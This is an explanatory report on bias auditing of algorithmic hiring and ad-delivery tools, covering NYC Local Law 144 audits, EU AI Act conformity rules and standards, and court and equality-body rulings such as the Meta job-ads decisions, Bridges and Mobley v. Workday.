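Auditors normally have to use *historical data*, meaning records of the tool's real use, and they may pool records from several employers. An employer can rely on the pooled result if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. DCWP doesn't require the employers to have been hiring for the same kind of job, so the pooled result can hide a disparity at any one employer.

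Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to share results from the same analyses. The rule allows this, but someone rejected by Pfizer may not be able to tell from such a report how the tool treated Pfizer's own applicants.

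If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor can use *test data* from another source. DCWP has not defined "statistically significant" or set requirements for test data. About 16% of the reports used test data. In at least one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, which would give every group similar rates however the real tool behaved.

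### What one auditor's "pass" covered

HackerRank runs coding tests for employers and sells software that flags candidates who may have had outside help. In July 2024 BABL AI, whose staff wrote the criterion-audit framework, gave this plagiarism detection software a "pass" overall and for each part of the audit. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results of the HackerRank's Plagiarism Detection System* (2024) is detailed enough to show what the "pass" meant.

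HackerRank did the bias testing itself. BABL AI inspected documents and data samples, interviewed employees and watched some of the calculations. Its "pass" is a formal opinion that the testing and results "presented by Company" followed BABL AI's criteria in all material respects. BABL AI states that the audit did not certify the software as "bias-free". The audit did not cover age or disability, and BABL AI takes no position on whether Local Law 144 applies to the software.

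The main results for race were as follows, with "not flagged" as the favourable outcome:

| | Applicants | Not flagged | Published impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 1,127 | 86.0% | 1.000 |
| Asian | 1,184 | 83.5% | 0.971 |
| White | 1,797 | 77.4% | 0.900 |
| Black | 1,070 | 76.2% | 0.866 |

Every ratio is above 0.80, but the differences look larger when comparing the shares of applicants flagged. The software flagged 23.8% of Black applicants and 22.6% of white applicants, compared with 14.0% of Hispanic applicants. The difference between the Black and Hispanic rates has a *z* of about 5.9, so chance is a very poor explanation for it. The report records a "pass" for calculating statistical significance but doesn't give the result.

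These rates also can't show whether the software flags honest applicants more often in some groups, which is probably what an honest applicant would most want to know. The audit did not try to separate flagged applicants who cheated from those who didn't.

The data may not have been legally acceptable. HackerRank didn't know applicants' race or sex, so it used software to guess them from names. BABL AI warned that this probably made the records "test data" and left the decision to DCWP. But DCWP's guide, published a year earlier, says that auditors cannot use inferred demographic data. When an audit uses test data, the rule also requires an explanation of why historical data was not used. HackerRank's published explanation mostly covers why it chose open-source software to guess race and sex.

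The records were also old, dating from November 2022 to February 2023. The law's one-year limit applies to the date of the audit, not the age of its data. An employer relying on this audit until July 2025 would have been using data more than two years old.

The published tables contain several mistakes that a reader can find with a calculator:

- The impact ratio for Black applicants should be 0.886, because 0.762/0.860 = 0.886.
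- Black men and Black women have identical rows, each with 807 applicants, although there were only 1,070 Black applicants in total.
- The labels for white and Asian applicants seem to be swapped in the table that combines race and sex. The "white" rows there add up to 1,100 people and the "Asian" rows to 1,621, but the table above has more white than Asian applicants.

HackerRank may have introduced these errors when it posted the report on its help pages. The errors probably don't hide a ratio below 0.80. If one of the two rows for Black applicants is correct, subtracting it from the total suggests that about 78% of the remaining applicants were not flagged. Still, the report has "pass" beside every criterion even though it lacks one ratio that the law requires.

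### How much missing data could change the ratios

HackerRank had no race label for another 1,053 applicants. Gerchick and colleagues show how to calculate the most that such a gap could matter. Suppose *s* of a group's *n* known applicants got the favourable result, and *x* applicants have no recorded race. The group's true rate must satisfy

$$\frac{s}{n+x} \le \text{rate} \le \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

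For HackerRank's Black applicants, *n* is 1,070 and *s* is about 815, so the rate is between 38% and 88%. If the Hispanic rate stays at 86%, the impact ratio is between 0.45 and 1.02. The lower ratio assumes that all 1,053 unlabelled people were Black and that the software flagged them all, which is extremely unlikely. If Black people made up the same share of the unlabelled applicants as of the labelled ones, about 217 of the unlabelled applicants would be Black, and the ratio would be between 0.74 and 0.93.

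Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits they collected lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Of the ratios they could calculate limits for, 70% could have been below 0.80 under the extreme assumption and 28% under the milder one. These percentages show how little the audits rule out and are not estimates of how many tools have a true ratio below 0.80.

### How many employers publish an audit

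For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), student investigators searched 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates, and found reports from 18 and notices from 13. Gerchick and colleagues later found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report.

Most of that software may fall outside the law, so these figures don't show that the other 98% broke it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell an employer that ignored the law from one that decided the law didn't cover its tool. An employer with an embarrassing result also has a reason to decide it needn't publish, so the published audits may be better than average.

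Wright and colleagues found that 96% of the published impact ratios were above 0.80, while Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below that threshold. These findings can both be true because one audit contains many ratios. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.80, an audit with 20 ratios would have a 56% chance of containing at least one below 0.80.

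The audits are also hard to track over time. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 follow-up to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some employers had posted the new report over the old one at the same web address. The researchers, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, recommend that employers submit every audit to a public archive run by the enforcing agency.

### Enforcement in New York

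In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a critical review of DCWP's first two years of enforcement. DCWP had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same group and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned such things as the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors and the data they used, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their employer, DCI Consulting, sells such audits.)

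The difference between one and 17 is good evidence that DCWP's checks were too shallow. It is weak evidence of how many employers comply, because all 32 came from lists of companies that had published an audit, which excluded any company that ignored the law completely.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints, and Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reports that the agency received only two about hiring tools in the period. When the Comptroller's auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, and the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. Candidates may also not have known they had grounds to complain, since an employer that skips the audit may well skip the notice to candidates too.

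DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better reviews of audits and more help from the city's technology office. But it refused to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

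Enforcement may now become tougher. Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP's commissioner in early 2026. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that his approach to AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. The agency has also gained money, staff and a research and analytics division. Fines under Local Law 144 can reach $1,500 per violation per day, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list the hiring tools they use.

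The city has not changed what an audit must contain. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. A bill introduced in May would create an AI oversight office inside DCWP to handle complaints and recommend enforcement. Neither sets a minimum impact ratio.

### What the AI Act requires of hiring tools

The AI Act treats high-risk AI somewhat like a lift or a toy. Before selling it, the provider has to show that it meets a list of requirements. Software that screens job applicants is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, as is software that assesses most people's creditworthiness. The following requirements matter most for bias:

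- **Data (Article 10).** The provider must examine its training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people on whom employers will use the system.
- **Testing (Article 9).** Before release, the provider must test the system against metrics and probability thresholds that it has set in advance.
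- **Accuracy (Article 15).** The system must be appropriately accurate for its purpose, and the instructions must state how accurate it is.
- **Information (Article 13).** Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how well the system works for particular groups.

The provider has to set the metric and the threshold in advance, but it chooses both. Suppose a screen passes 20% of men and 12% of women. It would fail if the provider had set a minimum impact ratio of 0.80, because its ratio is 0.60, but it could pass if the provider had set a maximum gap of 10 percentage points, because its gap is 8. The Act requires thresholds to suit the system's purpose, so an authority could challenge the 10-point limit, but the Act gives no number to compare it with.

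For hiring tools, the provider also does the *conformity assessment*, the formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. It reviews its own quality-management system and technical documents, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. An outside body takes part mainly for some biometric systems and for products whose own safety rules require outside assessment. The provider must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the system.

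The EU's check is therefore less independent than New York's, but it covers much more. EU providers must document where a tool's training data came from and show the documents to national authorities on request, while a New York auditor can ignore the data's origin.

These duties were originally due to apply to hiring tools from August 2026. The regulation that added the ban on nudification systems also postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list, including hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys. Until December 2027, a claim that a hiring tool "complies with the AI Act" usually can't mean that it has met a binding requirement on bias.

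### The presumption of conformity

Providers can get more specific instructions from *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. CEN and CENELEC are writing the ones for the AI Act. The Commission checks each finished standard against the Act and can then publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. If it does, a provider that follows the standard benefits from a *presumption of conformity*. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, public authorities that doubt the system's compliance then have to disprove it.

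Providers don't have to use the standards, but those that don't must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. The presumption covers only the requirements that a standard addresses. Following the standard on quality management, for example, doesn't create a presumption that a company's training data meet the rules on bias.

Well-known international standards don't automatically create the presumption of conformity. A vendor might advertise that it follows ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI, but the Commission considers the standard's goals and definitions too different from the Act's and has asked for a new standard on quality management.

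That new standard, EN 18286, shows how long the process can take. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), public consultation on the draft ran from October 2025 to January 2026, and the draft did not get the required approval at that stage. A further vote closed in June, and iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists a publication date of 4 August. The Commission reviews the standard after publication.

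### The draft standard on bias

The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is at an earlier stage ("prEN" means draft European standard). It covers how to define, measure and treat bias in both data and models. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*, this includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their ...".

The word "unwanted" has a reasonable explanation. Engineers often use "bias" for any systematic difference, and a tool that ranks applicants for nursing jobs should favour people with nursing qualifications. A standard needs some way to distinguish that preference from a preference for men.

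The scope is a problem because it refers to what the companies want. Suppose the specification for a screening tool limits the gap between men and women but doesn't mention age. The tool passes half of applicants under 50 and a quarter of those 50 or older. The provider could argue that it doesn't have to reduce this gap because the gap isn't "unwanted" under its specification.

That argument should fail under the Act. Article 10 covers biases that could lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, including age discrimination in employment, whatever a company wrote in its specification. The final standard may also cover such biases, since its scope "includes" unwanted biases but isn't expressly limited to them. If it doesn't cover them, following the standard should create no presumption of conformity regarding the age gap.

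CEN and CENELEC circulated a working draft in March 2026, and European trade unions proposed more guidance on reducing bias, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. The latest version is from November 2026, according to the project page of the German standards body DIN, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It is still a draft, so following it does not yet create a presumption of conformity. Providers may have little time to redesign their tests between the final version and December 2027.

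### Should standards bodies decide what counts as bias?

Davis and Schmidt (2025) argue in *Standardised bias?* that the Act hands difficult moral and political questions to organisations with mainly technical expertise. Standards bodies usually work by consensus, but experts disagree about what bias is and how to reduce it. A committee arguably lacks the authority to settle the question without consensus, but it may never finish if it waits for agreement. Its standard might also be too vague to help anyone, or so detailed that it suits hiring tools but not medical ones.

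There are still good reasons to involve standards bodies. Legislators can't write detailed tests for every kind of AI, and standards are easier to update than laws. Standards also give companies a clearer idea of what authorities expect. In January 2025 the Commission responded to some of the criticism by drafting instructions for CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise in fundamental rights. Davis and Schmidt welcome this but doubt that it solves the problem, and they admit that criticising the arrangement is easier than suggesting a better one.

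Outside groups can comment on the committee's drafts, but only the national standards bodies can vote. Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* counts 17 partner or liaison organisations on the committee, including trade unions, a consumer group and the European network of equality bodies.

The objection is much stronger for some parts of a bias standard than for others. A committee of engineers is well placed to decide how to report uncertainty, how to handle missing data and when invented data are acceptable. New York's law left most of this open, and one resulting audit analysed random numbers. But EU courts decide case by case how large a gap is too large and what justifies it. A threshold in a standard could help providers decide when to investigate, but it would not bind a court hearing a discrimination claim.

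### Discrimination claims after a pass

An employer that complies with Local Law 144 can still lose a discrimination case. The text of the law, New York City Council's *Int. No. 1894-A*, preserves candidates' right to sue and the powers of the city's Commission on Human Rights. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) checks only whether employers have done the required audits and given the required notices, and it refers discrimination complaints to the Commission.

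An audit also leaves out most of what an employer would need for its defence. According to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, amendments to New York's anti-discrimination rules may make an employer liable for an AI tool's discriminatory impact unless it can show that the tool is job-related and necessary, and that no less discriminatory practice would meet the same need. A table of impact ratios contains no evidence on these points. Publishing the table may even help a claimant, since a ratio of 0.33, for example, would reveal the disparity to rejected applicants.

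In the EU, the presumption of conformity applies to the AI Act's requirements, while a discrimination claim arises under separate laws and is usually against the employer. Suppose a provider follows every relevant harmonised standard for its hiring tool, and a warehouse company uses the tool as instructed, but it passes 50% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants. An authority acting against the provider under the AI Act would have to disprove conformity. But a rejected woman suing the company could use the gap to raise a presumption of indirect discrimination, and the company would then have to justify using the tool. The provider's declaration of conformity might show that the company chose the tool carefully, but that is not a defence to indirect discrimination.

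## How developers, regulators and courts use the results

A developer is usually the first to see its model's results on bias tests. Outsiders mostly learn them from the system card the developer publishes with the model.

### Bias results in system cards

The system cards for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5 both include BBQ, the stereotype test described earlier. On questions whose text gives the answer, GPT-5's reasoning model was slightly less accurate than its predecessor, o3, and OpenAI still released it. That was probably reasonable, because a small drop in BBQ accuracy is poor evidence of discrimination. But the decision suggests that OpenAI reported the score to inform readers and did not treat it as a condition of release.

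OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework listing the model capabilities that require extra safeguards. The 2025 versions covered dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, but none set a limit for demographic bias. A developer could apparently publish a poor bias score and still release the model without breaking its own framework.

Comparing each new version of a model with the last would be more useful than requiring a minimum BBQ score, which nearly every recent model would reach. For example, a developer could run the same 5,000 pairs of CVs, differing only in the name, through both versions and delay the release if the gap in selection rates between names grew by more than two percentage points. If changing the name changes the decision in a tenth of pairs, chance alone would rarely move the gap by more than about 1.2 points.

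### What an employer can do about a disparity

Suppose an employer finds that its screening software passes 500 of 1,000 male applicants and 350 of 1,000 female applicants. The employer should check the figures before changing the software, because duplicate applications or a mislabelled column could produce a gap this large.

The employer also has to decide whether to keep using the screen while it investigates. If changing only an applicant's name changes decisions, the employer should normally stop using the screen at once, because it is unlikely to find a lawful reason for the difference. A gap in outcomes between real male and female applicants might have a good explanation, so the employer could keep using the screen and have recruiters review the applications it rejects.

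Rerunning the recorded applications with one input removed at a time can help to find the cause. It is also a good way to start looking for a less discriminatory alternative. Suppose the vendor builds two other versions of the screen. The employer adjusts each to pass 850 people, as the current one does, because a more lenient screen tends to have a higher impact ratio whatever inputs it uses. It then runs all three on the original applications of 200 employees who turned out to be strong performers:

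| Version | Men passing | Women passing | Impact ratio | Strong performers passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 500 | 350 | 0.70 | 150 of 200 |
| Ignores career breaks | 450 | 400 | 0.89 | 148 of 200 |
| Also ignores years of experience | 430 | 420 | 0.98 | 130 of 200 |

The 200 employees need to have been hired before the employer introduced the screen. Everyone hired through the screen passed it, so including them would make it look better than it is. The employer should also check how it identified strong performers, because managers' reviews can be biased too.

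Ignoring career breaks removes most of the disparity and loses only two strong performers. If the two versions disagree about 12 of the 200, the one-point difference between them has a margin of error of about 3.4 points. The employer can't be sure that the versions are equally good, but it has no evidence of a serious loss. An employer that saw these figures and kept the current screen would give a claimant good evidence of a less discriminatory alternative. It would have a much better argument for refusing the last version, which loses 20 strong performers.

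The employer then needs to test the chosen version on new applicants, because the best of several versions often looks better than it is. If the screen passes 450 of the next 1,000 men and 400 of the next 1,000 women, the 95% confidence interval for the impact ratio runs from just above 0.80 to 0.98. The retest should also cover race, age and disability, in case the change has made things worse for another group. It should report how many people pass, because a screen that passed 350 men and 350 women would have an impact ratio of 1 even if no more women passed than before.

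From then on, the employer should retest whenever the system changes, hiring begins for a different kind of job, or someone complains. Tests at fixed intervals help catch gradual changes in who applies. The employer should record each result, who decided what to do about it, and why. The reasons for rejecting an alternative matter most, because a court may ask about them years later.

### Does testing create evidence for opponents?

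Companies fear that a bias test will be used as evidence against them in a lawsuit. If an employer finds a disparity and does nothing, the report can help a claimant prove that the employer knew about it. Some companies therefore test under *legal privilege*, which lets a client keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court. In the United States, privilege may cover a bias report that a lawyer commissions to give legal advice. A related rule protects documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit.

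The Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that attorney-client privilege protects communications, not the underlying facts. So a claimant who can't see the report can still ask for the applications and the software's decisions, and an expert can calculate the same impact ratio from them. Copying a lawyer into an email about a routine quarterly test also doesn't make the test privileged.

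Privilege can also prevent a company from benefiting from its own tests. An employer that tells a court its testing found no bias will generally have to disclose that testing to the other side. In California, where good anti-bias testing can support a defence, an employer that keeps its tests secret gives up this advantage. A sensible compromise is to treat routine tests as ordinary business records and reserve privilege for lawyers' advice about what the results mean.

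Since 1996, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has stopped claimants and agencies from using a lender's "self-test" against the lender, provided that the lender corrects any likely violation it finds. The protection covers only tests that create new information, such as sending out matched testers, and not analysis of existing loan files. A name-swap test with invented applications therefore seems to qualify, but an outcome analysis would not. The lender loses the protection if it cites the results in its own defence.

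The best reply to companies that fear testing is that ignorance is often not a defence. Claims of disparate impact in the US and indirect discrimination in the EU don't require the company to have known about the disparity. A company that never tests can still lose such a case, and it will have missed the chance to fix the problem cheaply. But if outsiders can't test a system and lawsuits are rare, a cynical company might reasonably expect to save money by not testing.

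Breeze, a Dutch dating app, chose to check its algorithm for discrimination. According to *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025), the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided in 2023 that the company had good reason to suspect its algorithm discriminated against dark-skinned users, and therefore had to prevent this. Breeze would have had to obey the law against discrimination even without that instruction.

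### Testing Facebook's job advertisements

The same Dutch institute is one of Europe's *equality bodies*, public institutions that handle discrimination complaints and promote equal treatment. In 2025 it and its French counterpart, the Défenseur des droits, both ruled against Meta over how Facebook distributes job advertisements. The evidence came from a fairly simple test by the campaign group Global Witness.

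In spring 2023 Global Witness posted nine gender-neutral ads on Facebook that linked to real vacancies, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Dutch organization accuses Facebook of gender discrimination in job vacancy ads* (2023). It specified only that the audience should be adults who lived in the target country or had recently been there. Facebook then showed the ads to the users it predicted were most likely to click, according to Global Witness' *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023). Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination* (2023) reports that Global Witness got the results from Facebook's Ad Manager.

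Ekklesia reported that in the Netherlands, 97% of the people who saw the ad for a receptionist were women, and 79% of those who saw the ad for a chef were men. In France, men made up 12% of the audience for the psychologist ad, and women made up a quarter of the audience for the pilot ad. Global Witness also ran the test in four other countries. Across all six, men made up 90.9% of the people who saw ads for mechanics.

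These figures can't be explained by women using Facebook more than men, or by other advertisers paying more to reach men. Either would skew the audience for every job in the same direction, but receptionist ads skewed towards women and chef ads towards men, even though the advertiser's instructions were the same. The most likely explanation is Facebook's predictions about who would click. The test can't show whether those predictions were accurate, and it did not measure whether anyone missed out on a job.

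Meta answered that it did not allow advertisers to target job ads by gender. That doesn't explain the result, because Global Witness had not targeted by gender and the audiences were still heavily skewed. According to Global Witness, a Facebook spokesperson had said after an earlier test in the UK that the system tries to show people the ads that will interest them most. This comes closer to explaining the result, but it doesn't address the complaint that the system relies on stereotypes to choose those ads.

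### From a skewed audience to a finding of discrimination

The Dutch institute issued its decision on 18 February 2025. Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in*, a summary by the complainants' lawyers, gives the main steps, and press coverage adds some of what Meta conceded:

1. **The law applied to Meta.** Showing people job ads on Facebook is a "service" under Dutch equal treatment law, so the complainants did not need to sue an employer or find a rejected applicant.
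2. **The test raised a presumption.** The institute accepted Global Witness's research as enough to presume indirect discrimination, and Meta then had to rebut it.
3. **Meta did not rebut it.** Meta acknowledged that gender could be one of the algorithm's data points, and did not refute that this could promote stereotyping, according to Dotto, in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*.
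4. **Meta had a duty to check.** The institute held that Meta must monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and take measures against it, and that Meta had not shown it did so.

The presumption seems to have made the biggest difference, because without it Global Witness would have had to explain an algorithm it could not inspect. Meta could have rerun the delivery system without gender data or produced records of its own monitoring. Companies that don't test may therefore have no evidence to offer when the burden of proof moves to them.

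The algorithm learns from users' clicks, as MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* points out. If women have clicked on more receptionist ads in the past, Facebook may show them more such ads, which then collect more clicks from women. Meta could argue that this gives people what they want. Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, replies that a group's average interests don't justify treating every member as if they shared them. He compares this with the US Supreme Court's rejection of a railway's argument that its segregated dining arrangements served passengers fairly on average. (Brody formerly led the legal team behind a lawsuit over Meta's education ads.)

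Meta would also have trouble arguing that skewed delivery is unavoidable. Brody reports that researchers at the University of Southern California ran the same job ads on Facebook and LinkedIn and found a statistically significant gender bias only on Facebook. After the Justice Department sued in 2022, Meta agreed to change how it delivers ads for housing, jobs and credit in the United States. This is good evidence that Meta could at least have tried something similar in Europe, although Brody notes that newer research has found faults in the American system.

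The Dutch institute found *indirect* discrimination in Meta's case. According to the Council of Europe's *Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination*, a Finnish tribunal found *direct* discrimination by a lender whose credit scores used gender, language, age and place of residence. The findings may differ because the Finnish tribunal knew what went into the score, while Meta had conceded only that gender could be part of its algorithm.

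### What the decisions can change

The Dutch decision is not legally binding, but a court hearing the same dispute would have to consider it, according to experts cited by Dotto. The Défenseur des droits reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025, finding that Facebook's system indirectly discriminates by treating users differently because of their gender. Meta rejected the ruling (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025).

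France's Défenseur des droits can recommend changes and submit its analysis to courts. Its *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* gives several examples of judges who reached the same conclusions as it had. The report also describes two changes that may help anyone who takes a case like this to court. A law of April 2025 lets more associations bring group actions. France's highest civil court has also held that the lighter burden of proof in discrimination cases applies to group actions, and that judges must consider the claimant's evidence as a whole.

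Equality bodies can run tests themselves. In another case from 2025, a French medical centre told a patient that it did not accept people with state-subsidised health cover. Staff of the Défenseur des droits, the country's equality body, phoned the centre and found the same practice. The centre admitted a mistake but said it was not typical. The equality body still found enough evidence to presume discrimination, because the calls supported the patient's account.

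### Documents and tests under the AI Act

Equality bodies may soon be able to examine more than a system's outputs. *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (Mittelstadt, 2024) describes two powers that Article 77 of the Act gives to bodies that national governments have named. These bodies can obtain any documents that the Act requires companies to keep, if they need them for their work. If the documents aren't enough, they can ask the national *market surveillance authority*, which enforces the Act, to have the system tested, and can collaborate in the evaluation.

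In a case like Facebook's, the documents might show whether gender was an input, which groups the company had compared and what it did about any disparity. Investigators could then run the same ads with and without gender data. If the receptionist ad's audience fell from 97% women to 60%, the gender data would explain most of the skew. If it stayed at 97%, they would look at other inputs, such as browsing history.

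These powers mainly help with high-risk systems, whose providers have to document their testing. The Act's high-risk list includes AI intended for placing targeted job ads, but Meta could argue that its system is a general one for all kinds of ads. The duties for uses on this list don't apply until December 2027, so equality bodies may find few documents to request before then. Lawmakers also amended the Act in 2026, after Mittelstadt wrote his guide, so an equality body should check the current procedure.

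The documents will be only as informative as the provider's own testing. A provider that tested only for sex bias will have little to hand over about race, but investigators would at least learn from that gap which test to request.

Investigators can sometimes get good evidence without the Act. An audit of the Dutch agency that pays student grants found that its fraud-detection system gave higher risk scores to students with a non-European migration background. Officials also picked these students for home visits more often. According to the Council of Europe, the agency acknowledged this. Because the audit examined real decisions about students, the agency could not object that the test conditions differed from actual use.

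### The police force that did not check

In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the police lost partly because they had not investigated whether their software was biased. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the force's use of live facial recognition in Cardiff. The software compared the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people and alerted an officer to possible matches.

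British public bodies must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. The Court of Appeal held that the police had breached this duty because they had never tried to satisfy themselves that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. The court did not find that the software was biased, and Bridges did not have to prove that it was.

The police did have some figures, which showed that 124 of 188 alerts for men were wrong (66%), as were 84 of 102 alerts for women (82%). A police witness had seen no sign of sex bias, and said that many of the wrong alerts for women involved two people on the list, whose faces the software matched unusually often.

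But these figures covered only people who triggered an alert. The system automatically deleted the data on everyone else, so nobody could calculate how often an innocent man or woman who walked past the cameras would trigger one. The answer could point either way:

| If the cameras scanned | Men wrongly matched | Women wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 men and 50,000 women | 0.25% | 0.17% |
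| 80,000 men and 20,000 women | 0.16% | 0.42% |

The manufacturer had refused to reveal details of its training data, which it considered commercially confidential. The court understood why, but held that the refusal did not excuse the police from their duty. It also did not accept that having an officer check each match was enough. A public body in this position could make independent testing a condition of buying the software, or test the software on volunteers whose race and sex the body knows.

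The duty in *Bridges* applies to public authorities, so a private employer would not usually lose a case on this ground. But the Dutch institute similarly found that Meta, a private company, had a duty to monitor its algorithm. In both cases, the claimants won without knowing how the software worked, partly because the organisation responsible had not done enough to find out.

### What no court has decided about Workday

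No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates, though *Mobley v. Workday* is often called a landmark case on AI hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in 2023. He alleges that employers using its platform rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

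Most of the rulings so far concern the *pleadings*, the documents in which each side sets out its case. When a defendant asks a US court to dismiss a claim at this stage, the judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to argue that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software. In 2025 she gave preliminary approval for the age claim to go ahead on behalf of other applicants.

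Her ruling of 22 June 2026 dealt with further claims, as Sellers reports:

| Issue | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Whether California law can cover applicants and jobs outside the state | Yes, because Workday allegedly directed the conduct from its California headquarters |
| Whether the software uses signs of disability, such as gaps in employment | The claim may continue |
| Discrimination against Asian American applicants | Dismissed on procedural grounds |
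| Discrimination against Black applicants, women and people over 40 | Still part of the case |

In August, the headline *AI Weeds Out Older and Minority Job Applicants, Lawsuit Against Workday Claims* (Bramwell, 2026) still presented the discrimination as a claim. Workday denies the claim, saying that it tests its products rigorously and that its technology looks only at job qualifications.

Neither side's public argument settles much. One of Mobley's rejections arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which is good evidence that software made the decision but no evidence of why. If every applicant had a 2% chance of success with each application, about 13% of people who applied for 100 jobs would be rejected every time, so a hundred rejections would not be rare. According to court filings, about 1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday's tools. That shows how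 much is at stake, but a disparity can't be calculated from rejections alone.

Workday's statement that it ignores protected traits doesn't answer a claim of disparate impact. Its tests might, but Workday would probably have to let Mobley's experts examine them.

To test the claim about employment gaps, an expert could take recorded applications, add or remove a gap, and rerun the software. Suppose it passes 50% of applications without a gap and 30% of the same applications with one, so that a gap lowers the pass rate by 20 percentage points. If 40% of disabled applicants and 15% of other applicants have gaps, and the groups are otherwise alike, the software would pass 42% of disabled applicants and 47% of the others, a difference of only five points.

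Mobley may not need to show a difference between groups larger than five points, because the Americans with Disabilities Act also restricts selection criteria that "tend to screen out" an individual with a disability. He would still need to show that the software penalised employment gaps when he applied. Workday could then argue that recent experience matters for the jobs he applied for, but it would need evidence from the employers about how people with employment gaps perform once hired.
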